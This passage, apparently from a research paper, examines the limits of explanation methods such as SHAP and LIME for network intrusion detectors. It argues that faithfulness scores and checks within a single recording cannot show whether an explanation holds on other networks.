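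These scores combine the quality of the explanation with that of the detector. If a detector relies on the IP TTL, a correct explanation will score badly and an incorrect one that lists packet rates will score well. The scores help find detectors that need a closer look, but they cannot show whether an explanation is faithful. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) similarly notes that SHAP and LIME describe associations within a trained model and do not by themselves establish causal relevance.

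Checking a rule on more flows from the same recording corrects a hasty generalisation, but it cannot show whether the rule holds for traffic the recording lacks. Kitsune's agreement scores, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.6, varied with which packets Kumar and Thing explained, even though all the packets came from one recording. Differences can be larger between networks, because a fixed detector's feature ranking can change when the flows change. An explanation correct for every flow in the training recording may therefore give the wrong reason for an alarm elsewhere.
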